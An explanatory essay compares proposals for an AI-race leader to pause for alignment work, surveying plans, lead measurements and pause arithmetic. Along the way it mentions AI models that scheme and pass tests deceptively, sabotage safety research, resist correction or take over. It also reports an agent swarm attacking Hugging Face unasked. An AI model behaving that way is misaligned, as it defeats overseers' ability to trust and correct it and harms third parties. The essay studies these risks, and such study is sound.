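# Whether a frontrunner would spend its lead in an AI race on alignment

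## The claim that a lead buys time for alignment

In an AI race, companies or countries compete to be first to build more capable artificial intelligence. The frontrunner is the competitor with the most capable systems at a given time, and its lead is the time, usually some months, that the nearest rival would need to match its present capability. Several strategists have proposed that an actor far enough ahead could slow down, make its systems safe, and resume before anyone caught up. The proposal's best-known advocates have written far more about what a lead makes possible than about what a frontrunner would choose.

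In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if there is no actual rival. He thinks the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly had they not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one. On his account, how far competitors put speed before safety depends on things like how close the race is, how many competitors there are, how far they share the same aims, and what they believe about these conditions, whether or not those beliefs are true.

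### Why alignment needs time

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Bostrom calls much the same thing the control problem. Alignment is hard partly because developers don't specify line by line what a modern AI system will do. They choose a general design and a body of data, and training then adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system (the "model") performs well. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei likens this to growing a plant, where people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that grows. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable models, and he admits that developers cannot say at any precise level why a model makes the choices it does.

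Testing a model's behavior has limits, because a model that had learned to deceive could behave well under test. Amodei compares questioning such a model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may teach you something but is no basis for trust. He therefore wants faster progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so that developers can check a model without relying on how it behaves.

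In principle, researchers could do the safety work before or while they develop an AI. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) suggests that this might not be enough, because developers may be able to invent or install some necessary part of the control mechanism only once the rest of the system is highly developed. Suppose that part takes six months of extra work on an otherwise finished AI. In a tight race, a team that does the work may lose first place to a less careful one, and if enough teams are near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. Safety measures can also make a system perform worse. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a handicap that no team in a close race could accept on its own.

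In his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into about a year. Before each large step up in capability, developers would need strong evidence that their alignment methods would still work, and they would have very little human time to collect it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that, at that speed, society by default has no time to make its choices through extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

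### How the claim's advocates state it

Bostrom briefly makes the claim in his 2014 book. He writes that it is desirable for a leader to know it is leading, because it then knows it has some margin for additional precautions. His fullest illustration concerns emulations, which are human minds copied into software by scanning brains. If the group that first built them had a six-month lead, and the emulations ran 100,000 times faster than a brain, the emulations could work on the control problem for fifty thousand years of their own time before they faced competition from other emulations. According to the 2017 article, a frontrunner with a sizeable lead might have enough slack to adopt safety measures that reduce efficiency without losing first place, and it might need those measures only until better ones became available.

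Aschenbrenner applies this argument to national strategy. He argues that only a healthy lead would give the United States and its democratic allies a margin of error in the dangerous period around superintelligence, and that they could "cash in" parts of that lead to get safety right. For example, they might need to delay for six months in the middle of the acceleration. He thinks this is feasible with a two-year lead, but with a lead of only two months, he writes, "we have no margin at all for safety".

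The usual talk of "spending" a lead comes from Amodei. He supports export controls that keep advanced chips from China, partly because they could create a "security buffer". If the democracies have a clear lead as they approach very powerful AI, he writes, "we may be able to 'spend' a portion of that lead" to put interpretability on a firmer footing first, and still stay ahead of authoritarian rivals. If the United States and China got there at the same time, he thinks geopolitical incentives would make any slowdown essentially impossible. Amodei describes an option that a lead would create, but he doesn't predict that anyone would take it.

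Some proposals call for the whole field to slow down, not only the frontrunner. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040. A frontrunner with a lead of months could not wait that long without being overtaken, so such a plan has to bind the followers as well.

### Four steps, any of which can fail

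The argument that a frontrunner will spend its lead on alignment needs four things to be true:

1. A lead exists.
2. The leader knows that it has one.
3. The leader chooses to slow down.
4. The time gained goes to alignment.

A lead can disappear, or turn out never to have existed. Bostrom describes imitation as a headwind that slows the leader and helps those behind, since copying ideas is easier than finding them. Theft is a greater threat because it would erase the lead at once, and the victim might still believe it was ahead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model.

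A leader can underestimate or overestimate its lead. The Allies underestimated theirs when they raced against a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. A leader that makes this mistake never uses the months it has to spare, while one that overestimates its lead pauses when it can't safely do so and loses first place to a competitor it had discounted.

Even a leader that knows it is ahead has uses for the time other than alignment. Bostrom describes a case in which an AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, with the system driving most of its own improvement after the first nine months. A project that starts six months before its rival would finish three months before the rival reached the nine-month point, and could use that interval to disable its competitors and make its position permanent. On his numbers, the leader could pause for up to three months and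 still finish before the rival got that far. A six-month pause would erase its lead.

Aschenbrenner's view that a lead buys time for alignment is in tension with his view that a lead of mere months on superintelligence might be militarily decisive. He doubts that any arms control treaty could survive the temptation this creates. But the more a lead is worth in a war, the more a government gives up by spending any of it on safety. He replies that a narrow win in a neck-and-neck race would likely be pyrrhic. Whether that would persuade a government depends on how likely its leaders think they are to lose control of their own system, and the evidence on this may well stay ambiguous until late. Some people would also rather not wait at all. Bostrom points out that anyone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to hurry, since nearly all of them will be dead within a century unless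 some radical technology changes that.

A leader can slow down without doing more alignment work, for example because it has run short of chips or wants to polish a product. Even a sincere alignment effort can fall short. Aschenbrenner expects companies to hand much of the alignment research to AI systems, and he worries that this work will fall behind automated capabilities research because it has fewer reliable measures of success.

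Even if all four steps hold, the time could still be too short. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, an online page on this question, rejects the idea that a lead in good hands would help much. It argues that alignment takes a great deal of trial and error, that advanced AI leaves no room for error, and that today's engineers lack the scientific understanding to succeed. If this is right, a leader's willingness matters less, but it still matters, because a leader who will not stop for six months is unlikely to stop for ten years.

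### What spending can look like

"Slowing down" covers several acts, and they draw on the lead very differently.

- The leader can start training its next model later. This is the plainest form. If the rival keeps its pace, each month of delay costs a month of lead, so that a leader eight months ahead who waits for six has two left.
- It can finish a model and hold back the release. That costs revenue and customers, but perhaps none of the lead, because the company's own researchers can go on using the model. It may even protect the lead: rivals often catch up by distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a better one, and they cannot do that with a model they cannot reach.
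- It can build a model and decline to use it for further AI research. If AI systems are by then doing much of the work that produces their successors (recursive self-improvement), this is probably the most expensive choice of all, since the leader switches off its own engine while its pursuers keep theirs running.
- It can move staff and computing power from capabilities to safety. Aschenbrenner wants companies to be willing to commit a large fraction of their computing power in this way. No launch date need slip, and outsiders can hardly see it happen.

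A frontrunner could also use its lead to run a safer but weaker system, as in Bostrom's example of the hundredfold slowdown. If some of the safety work needs the finished system, a pause before training achieves less than a pause after it. Bostrom seems to have since moved further towards favouring the later pause. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a magazine account of a later paper of his, he now favours a brief pause once the capability exists, so that researchers can learn quickly from studying the systems themselves before full deployment, and he thinks very long delays are rarely worthwhile.

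The distinction matters when a company announces that it has delayed something for safety. Delaying a release while research continues at full speed may be a good precaution against misuse by customers, but it gives alignment researchers more time only if the next model is also delayed.

### A company's lead and a country's lead

Bostrom mostly writes of "projects" and "teams", which could be any kind of actor. Aschenbrenner and Amodei write about the lead of one group of countries over another. The two kinds of lead differ when a country has more than one strong company. Suppose a company is two months ahead of a domestic rival and twelve months ahead of the nearest foreign one. Acting alone, it can spend two months on alignment before the domestic rival catches up. The country has a twelve-month lead, but it can use all of it only if its leading companies all slow down together, whether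 by law, agreement or merger.

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to make that decision, because he predicts that it will end up in charge of a single project into which the leading companies merge, more or less voluntarily. Amodei's essay describes no such mechanism. In a footnote to its sentence about spending the lead, he was "quite skeptical" that even companies in democratic countries could slow down to address risk, given the economic value of AI, and compared it to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that this evidence would most likely come from interpretability. In his view, then, the research that a pause is meant to make time for is also the research most likely to persuade anyone to pause. That is a good reason to fund it early without counting on a pause.

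In a race between companies, Bostrom expects most of the harm to come from dropped precautions. In a race between states, he also sees a risk of violence, because a country that thinks it is losing may attack the leader's project, and the leader, expecting this, may attack first. A government that uses a national lead to pause therefore stays exposed to attack for longer, and it has to weigh that risk against any safety the pause gains.

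### Four questions to put to any leader

History and the AI industry both supply cases of actors who were ahead. Whether a given case supports the claim depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Was the actor ahead, and did it know?
2. Did it slow down?
3. Did it use the time for safety?
4. What became of the lead?

A laggard that delays a product has no lead to use, so its restraint is weak evidence about frontrunners. An actor that was ahead without knowing it shows how fear affects decisions, but its behavior is little evidence of what a confident leader would choose. Comparing an actor's pace with its own earlier plans helps show whether it slowed down. What its researchers worked on is better evidence of how it used the time than its public statements, which tend to describe any delay as prudence. What happened to the lead also matters, because a leader decides partly by looking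 at what happened to others. If those who paused fell behind, the next frontrunner will have learned to keep going. But if those who raced on still lost their lead to imitation or spies, they gained less by refusing to pause than they supposed.

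## How many months of alignment work the proposals assume

Published proposals for a frontrunner to pause for alignment work assume pauses of about two months to ten years. Most of these figures are based on how much time a particular group could get. A company acting alone could get months, a government a year or more, and two governments acting together perhaps a decade. Very few are based on an estimate of how long the work would take.

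### Five plans, ranked by political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), sorts possible responses by how much political will they need. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides ten years for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff (the period when AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it). Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for a focused safety effort.

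Plan C relies on the leading AI company to spend its lead of two to nine months on work against misalignment. The plan ends in a handoff, in which the company lets AI systems take over research on their successors and the related decisions. Greenblatt expects the handoff to be fast and possibly "janky". In Plan D, the company's leaders aren't willing to spend the lead. A small internal team with a limited share of the computing power tries to get useful safety research out of the AI systems and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, hardly anyone is trying, so the job is to create some political will.

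Greenblatt puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his figure for Plan D as about 45% and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

These are one researcher's tentative guesses, and they don show how much each month of work reduces risk. Plan A has 38 percentage points less risk than Plan D and about 120 more months, which averages to a third of a point per month. But Plan A also includes enforcement and governments that take the danger seriously, which presumably account for some of the 38 points. The early months probably also reduce risk more than the later ones, since a sensible team does the easiest and most useful work first. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should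 go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

### A decade by agreement between governments

The longest proposed pause is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario behind the call to delay superintelligence to 2040. In its main plan, also called Plan A, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, describe a decade of slower and more transparent development that allows time to solve alignment.

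Researchers would spend much of that decade with AI systems of about human level. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its writers said that many people would have access to these systems for many years and would, with luck, make progress on the harder problems. One such problem is whether AI systems can become philosophically competent enough for people to rely on their answers to questions that no test can settle. The writer agreed that this might be very difficult and might not happen by default. The ten-year figure therefore reflects a hope that the problem can be solved in that time, and nobody derived it from a research schedule.

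Plan A is openly a recommendation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the story begins on the way to a badly controlled intelligence explosion and then gives America some extra foresight and determination. The plan therefore assumes the willingness to stop.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a difficulty with pausing for ten years. The deal pauses software progress from about 2030, but the world keeps building chips. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten thousandfold by 2040. The extra chips could help with safety, since alignment experiments need them too. But if the deal broke down in, say, 2036, the intelligence explosion would start with many more chips and run much faster than it would have without the pause. A ten-year pause is therefore better than a one-year pause only if the agreement is likely to last.

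### What a willing company would do with its months

The AI Futures Project also published a technical roadmap, as a supplement to *AI 2040*, for a world with far less time. It is a very rough draft written from the perspective of Plan C, in which a responsible company is in front and its rivals would overtake it within one to twelve months. The company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But by default they lean towards going ahead, and they will run a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

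On this roadmap, the company keeps scaling until its models could do both AI research and safety research by themselves if they were trustworthy. It then pauses, meaning it stops raising their general ability. A month of pause is worth more at this stage than earlier, because better models do more safety work per month and are closer to the systems whose alignment matters most. Waiting this long adds some risk of losing control while scaling.

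During the pause, researchers attack their own safeguards to see whether a model trying to cause harm could get past them. They build models with deliberate faults, such as a tendency to scheme (behave well in tests while pursuing other aims), and practice removing them. Once they have some confidence that the real model isn't scheming, they test how it behaves on the kind of work it would do after the handoff. They train it on some of those tests and hold others back to check whether the good behavior carries over.

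By the end of the alignment work, the models should follow human instructions that come through the proper channel and should not resist correction. They should also do competent research on open-ended questions whose answers are hard to check. The company keeps part of its lead for after the handoff, because the AI systems will need time to build their own successors carefully while competitors close in.

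The group thinks a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows the plan, and it expects real companies to behave less reasonably. It guesses that they will scale past the point where they ought to stop, then drift into a handoff that nobody chose because people have become too slow to follow what is going on.

If American companies protect their models and algorithms badly and China advances mainly by copying them, an American slowdown has very little downside because it slows China too. The roadmap suggests that American companies might then go at whatever speed China would manage on its own.

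The roadmap also considers a company that stops and lets itself fall behind so that it can put everything into safety research and give the results away. The group thinks this might prove the right choice in hindsight, but that chief executives will almost certainly refuse it. Josh Clymer had allowed for the same possibility in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), which follows a fictional responsible company called Magma. Magma can end with AI systems that can replace its human safety researchers, with a long pause that other developers join, or with what Clymer calls self-destruction, where it lets others overtake it.

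### Two months, in the slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has the shortest lead of any success story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of a Chinese rival when its researchers find evidence that its newest model is misaligned. A committee of company executives and government officials votes on what to do, and in one of the scenario's two endings it decides to slow down.

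OpenBrain then brings in outside alignment researchers, shuts down the suspect model, and trains successors whose reasoning people can read. The government also gives it most of the computing power of its American competitors. Two months would not have been enough without this extra computing power, which comes from companies that did not threaten the national lead. Few real frontrunners could get chips this way, and none could without a government. *AI 2027* also warns that this ending is optimistic about how well the technical work would go.

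Two months may not allow many attempts. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes how work on a single model might go. Researchers audit the model at several points in its training, using many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they quickly look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as needed, and try again using what they learned. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or until it keeps failing in the same way and they have to change plans.

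If one round took a month, a two-month lead would allow two attempts and a nine-month lead would allow nine. More rounds are better, but not in proportion, because each retry leaks some information about the test into the training, and passing gradually becomes weaker evidence. For this reason, Amodei warned developers in a footnote to his 2025 essay not to let an interpretability test guide changes to the training too many times in one run.

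### Amodei's year or two

In his 2025 essay, Amodei estimated the lead at one or two years and hoped to spend part of it on interpretability. He wanted a kind of brain scan for models that would have a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power.

He was still some way off. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion. More encouragingly, one team at Anthropic had deliberately put a fault into a model, and several other teams had worked out what was wrong, some with the help of interpretability tools.

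By September 2026 Amodei wanted more than a lead, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he asks companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He thinks this could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers used the time for alignment. He says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares looking for alignment risks in that year's models to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can act in the world, deceive and cheat, so he argues that researchers can learn a great deal from them. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for a late pause.

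The time in this proposal no longer comes from anyone's lead. Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, which he says will need government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. He also wants the democracies to try for an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one. Evaluators can check that a company is keeping to its pace, but they add no time by themselves. The year or two would have to come from the agreements, which no single company can make alone.

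### The figures side by side

Aschenbrenner's possible six-month delay completes the set.

| Proposal | Time | Who has to agree | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan A | 10 years | Several governments | Heavy safety investment and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1–3 years | The US government | A focused safety effort |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2–9 months | The leading company | Work on misalignment, then a fast handoff |
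| Greenblatt, Plan D | Almost none | A small team inside the company | Getting safety research out of AI systems, then a plausibly safe handoff |
| Greenblatt, Plan E | None | Nobody yet | Building political will |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | 10 years | The US and Chinese governments | Solving alignment with the help of human-level AI |
| AI Futures Project, roadmap | Most of a 1–12 month lead | The leading company | Models fit to take over safety research |
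| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A lead of about 2 months | A committee of executives and officials | Replacing a misaligned model with one whose reasoning people can read |
| Amodei, 2025 | Part of a 1–2 year lead | Governments that control chip exports | Interpretability that can check a model |
| Amodei, 2026 | An extra 1–2 years | Companies in democracies, their governments, and if possible authoritarian states | Alignment research on current models |
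| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | About 6 months of a 2-year lead | The US government | Getting safety right in the middle of the acceleration |

The months of alignment work that would come from a company's own lead are the least certain, because they depend on how far ahead the company really is, and measured leads in AI are often short.

### What three months come to

Calendar months are a poor measure of alignment work if AI systems do much of the research. If a leader pauses for three months and its AI systems do research tasks ten times as fast as people, the simplest calculation gives it 30 months of research. Without some gain of this kind, a lead of a few months would be too short to matter much.

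The trouble is that some of the work doesn't speed up. An experiment waits for computing power, or a person has to read a result and decide whether to believe it. Let *s* be the share of the work that stays at its ordinary speed, measured by how long that work would take without any AI help. The overall speedup is then

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/10)

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. For a three-month pause it gives:

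| Share of work that stays slow | Overall speedup | Research done in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 months |
| 10% | 5.3 | 16 months |
| 20% | 3.6 | 11 months |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.5 months |

If a fifth of the work stays slow, almost two-thirds of the gain disappears. Even with infinitely fast AI, the three months would yield only 15 months of research if the same fifth stayed slow. Tenfold is also a generous figure. The roadmap's dangerous period starts when AI speeds up the labor of AI research about threefold. At that speed, with the same fifth slow, three months yield a little over six months of research.

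A pause can shorten the wait for computing power, because a company that stops training its next model frees many chips. If this gave the safety researchers five times as many chips, and the slow fifth of their work consisted entirely of waiting for experiments, that fifth would go five times as fast. Three months would then yield about 25 months of research.

More chips don't help people check research faster. Suppose the company's staff can check four months' worth of research per month, and its AI systems produce 30 months' worth in a quarter. The staff can check only 12 months' worth in that time, so the company has to discard the other 18 or accept them unchecked. Accepting unchecked work is riskier here than in most fields, because the research is supposed to establish whether the AI systems can be trusted, and a misaligned system would have a reason to sabotage it. The AI Futures Project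 expects human understanding to be the limit at this stage. It thinks smarter models would add little, because the company would have to hold them back until people caught up.

AI systems also speed up the follower. A rival that is nine months behind at its present speed could close that gap in three months if AI systems tripled its speed. So a lead tends to shrink in calendar time just when each month becomes most productive for safety research.

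A leader with far more chips than its rival can slow down without losing first place, by using only as much computing power on capabilities as the rival does and putting the rest into safety. But suppose AI has made progress ten times as fast as today's, and progress is proportional to computing power. Then even a tenfold cut in the computing power used for capabilities only returns the leader to today's speed, which already worries the people who want a pause.

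### Testing the figures against each other

Amodei's April 2025 essay gives an estimate that can be compared with his company's lead. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

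On the most favorable reading, the geniuses would come at the end of 2027 and the reliable scan in the spring of 2030, a gap of a little over two years. Even a two-year lead used in full would fall just short of that. If the dates were 2026 and 2035, the gap would be about nine years. Yet he suggested that a one- or two-year lead might decide whether the scan essentially works in time, and he wanted to use only part of that lead.

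These numbers can be reconciled in several ways. He would bet strongly on the work being done within five to ten years, so it could well finish sooner. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though that is an easier target than a dependable scan of very advanced AI, and it was a goal rather than a forecast. The essay also treats progress as a matter of degree, with each advance making a good outcome somewhat more likely. Powerful AI would also speed up the research.

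At the speedup of 3.6 from the example above, a one-year pause would yield about three and a half years of research, and a two-year pause a little over seven. A two-year lead would therefore fall within Amodei's range, while a one-year lead would fall short of it. The nine months at the top of Greenblatt's Plan C would yield about two and two-thirds years, and OpenBrain's two months about seven months. Plan C starts to look adequate only if nearly all of the work speeds up, or if interpretability turns out to need much less than five years. Interpretability is also only one part of alignment. Developers could learn from a perfect scan that a model is misaligned, but they would still have to find out how to make an aligned one.

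Amodei changed his mind partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. In the 2026 essay he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same level of misalignment could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, an extra year or two is useful only if the slowdown begins almost at once, and national governments rarely reach agreements that quickly.

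### When restraint helps

In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026), Joe Carlsmith discusses a limit of plans that depend on one company's lead. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the series. He calls any deliberate slowing of AI development "capability restraint". An actor that "burns a lead" slows down by itself without falling behind. An actor that drops out of the race slows down knowing it will fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will take that risk. Collective restraint means that several actors slow down together, by agreement or because a government makes them.

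One cautious actor can burn its lead on its own, and doing so concentrates power over AI less than a joint regime might. But it has only as much time as its lead gives it, which may not be much if everyone is racing, including those who race in order to have a lead to burn. A company that drops out can still do safety research for anyone who wants it, but the actors left in the race will keep posing the risk that made it leave.

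This is why Carlsmith turns to collective restraint, and he thinks the incentives for it may be better than people assume. He imagines your country and one rival. If your country rushes to superintelligence and the rival doesn't, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and if humanity survives, your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and if humanity survives, the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the world order is somewhere between one led by your country and one led by the rival.

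Suppose a government values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at *r*, the mixed order at halfway between the two, and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *r*)/2, so holding back is better whenever *r* is above about 0.11. On these numbers, a government would prefer to race alone only if it thought a rival's victory was almost as bad as extinction.

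If the rival does rush, letting it win is worth only 0.4*r*, so your government has a strong reason to try to get there first. This kind of game is called a stag hunt. Each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Each side's choice in a stag hunt therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and a government that announces that its rival will never slow down may help make that true.

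The example works only if both governments believe the extinction figures. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't take the risk of losing control seriously may rush regardless of what the other does, and may not even want a world in which both slow down. I expect this to be the most common way the argument fails in practice, since the evidence for them is still thin and many people will tell each government that the figures are absurd.

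Restraint can also backfire. Carlsmith worries mainly that an international regime would concentrate power over AI and that a badly judged slowdown would cede ground to authoritarian governments. He also mentions political backlash and the kind of built-up progress that Forethought objects to in Plan A. A ban strict enough to stop all dangerous development may also stop the alignment research it was meant to make time for.

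He is fairly pessimistic that even domestic regulation could slow rival companies together, and he thinks doing so internationally would be harder still. But frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage. For now he wants them to build the ability to slow AI development if stronger evidence of danger arrives.

### The objection that no lead is long enough

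On Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's view, a careful leader with a year to spend on alignment would do no better than a careless one with a week. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page that accompanies their book on superintelligence, compares AI engineers unfavorably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who neglected their safety manuals but had a device that physicists understood. AI engineers have no such manual, because nobody understands the inside of an AI system well enough to write one. The builder's good intentions don't help, since an AI doesn't pick up its preferences from the people around it. Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop, and they think this might not be very hard once world leaders recognize the danger.

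The usual reply is that partial progress still lowers the risk. Greenblatt's risk estimates fall as the time grows, and Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. Carlsmith also thinks technical safety work is worth doing even if alignment is difficult, especially work on making automated alignment researchers safe, and he disagrees with those who would give it up to campaign only for restraint.

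The reply holds even if alignment is all or nothing, as long as nobody knows how much time it needs. Suppose the time required is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years. Then each extra year adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. But if the work needs at least twenty years, as a pessimist might suppose, neither a one-year pause nor Plan A's decade improves the odds. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard the problem is and whether lessons from weaker models carry over to much stronger ones, and a frontrunner's good behavior can't settle either point.

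Partial progress can also do harm. A leader that has spent six months on alignment will want to believe the work succeeded, and its test results may well improve whether or not the model is any safer. If the pause mainly makes the leader more confident about continuing, it could make the leader more willing to build something dangerous. The roadmap's tests with held-out questions partly guard against this, but they work less well on a model that can tell when it is being tested.

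## How long AI leads last and why they feel insecure

Any plan to spend a lead depends on how long the lead is. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. Epoch has worked out which model had the highest score on each day since March 2023.

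OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for almost a year. Since then, between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

### Leads between companies

The seven-week figure understates how long a company stays in front, because the next model to take the lead is often from the same company. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1.

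But a company can stay at the top for a long time with a thin lead. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the best model from December 11, 2025 until the data ended in June 2026. Anthropic took 56 days to match OpenAI's December model and 84 days to match its March model. In June, 47 days after OpenAI released its April model, Anthropic came within a third of a point of it, well inside the margin of error. If OpenAI had stopped improving its models on any of those release dates, a rival would have caught up within two or three months at most.

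Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a similar figure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had decided on its own to delay its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or China by more than six months to a year. Amodei can see his own company's unreleased models, so he knows more than an outsider. He also has a reason to describe leads as short, since a short lead makes a six-week delay look like a large sacrifice.

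### Leads between countries

Every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and that the gap was always between four and 14 months.

Another way to estimate the gap is to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one from January to May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to late 2025. This method favors the follower because it treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the gap rose to six months.

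The British government's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking, one of the skills that worry governments most. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese companies seemed to be catching up.

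That may not have continued. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking, although Epoch and the institute use different tests. The institute had also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps two American models made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing center, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

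### What the measurements miss

All of these figures use public release dates, but companies don't always release their best models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds about two months to the American lead, though this number is the author's guess.

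Public tests probably also make followers look closer to the leader than they are, since a company can tune its models to do well on tests it knows. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, Epoch's four-month gap might be closer to eight months. Some of the difference may arise because private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

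Epoch also revises past scores when it recalculates its index with new tests and models. Its score for OpenAI's April model rose by almost two points between the May edition and a later one. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, differ by about eight points, so two points represent about two months of progress. Epoch says these revisions rarely change the ranking much, but a company could easily misjudge its lead by a month or two.

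### A leader with two rivals

Suppose a company is three months ahead of a domestic rival and nine months ahead of a foreign one. It stops improving its models and moves its researchers to alignment. If both rivals keep their present pace, the domestic one catches up after three months, so the leader can spend at most three months on alignment without losing first place. To keep a one-month lead, it can spend at most two.

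If the domestic rival stops too, only the foreign company is still catching up, and the leader can spend up to nine months.

| Length of pause | Leader pauses alone: its lead over the domestic rival | Leader pauses alone: the country's lead over the foreign rival | Both pause: the leader's lead over the foreign rival | Both pause: the domestic rival's lead over the foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
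| 0 months | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 months | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 months | 3 behind | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 months | 6 behind | 6 | 0 | 3 behind |

If the leading company pauses alone, its country loses much less of its lead than the company does. After three months the domestic rival becomes the national frontrunner, and it stays six months ahead of the foreign company however long the first company waits. So the government has little reason to worry if one company pauses. But the pause also does less for safety than its length suggests, because it delays the world's most capable AI by at most three months. After that, the rival is building it.

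A nine-month joint pause would also be hard to arrange. The domestic rival is only six months ahead of the foreign one, so after six months it would fall to third place. It would then have good reason to leave the agreement, unless the law required it to stay or the leader shared some of its technology. Every other company less than nine months behind the leader would also have to stop, including all the leading American companies if Amodei's estimate is right.

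Greenblatt's Plan C assumes that a single company has a lead of two to nine months. Three months is near the bottom of that range and nine months is the top. Even with full domestic cooperation, the companies in this example don't get the one to three years that Plan B assumes.

### Why a leader doesn't trust its lead

The leader in the example knows how far ahead it is, but a real leader can see only its own unreleased models, not those of its rivals. American companies' habit of holding models back makes their lead over China larger than it looks, but it also makes each company's lead over the others less certain. A company that seems to be three months ahead may be only one month ahead if its rival finished a better model two months ago but hasn't released it.

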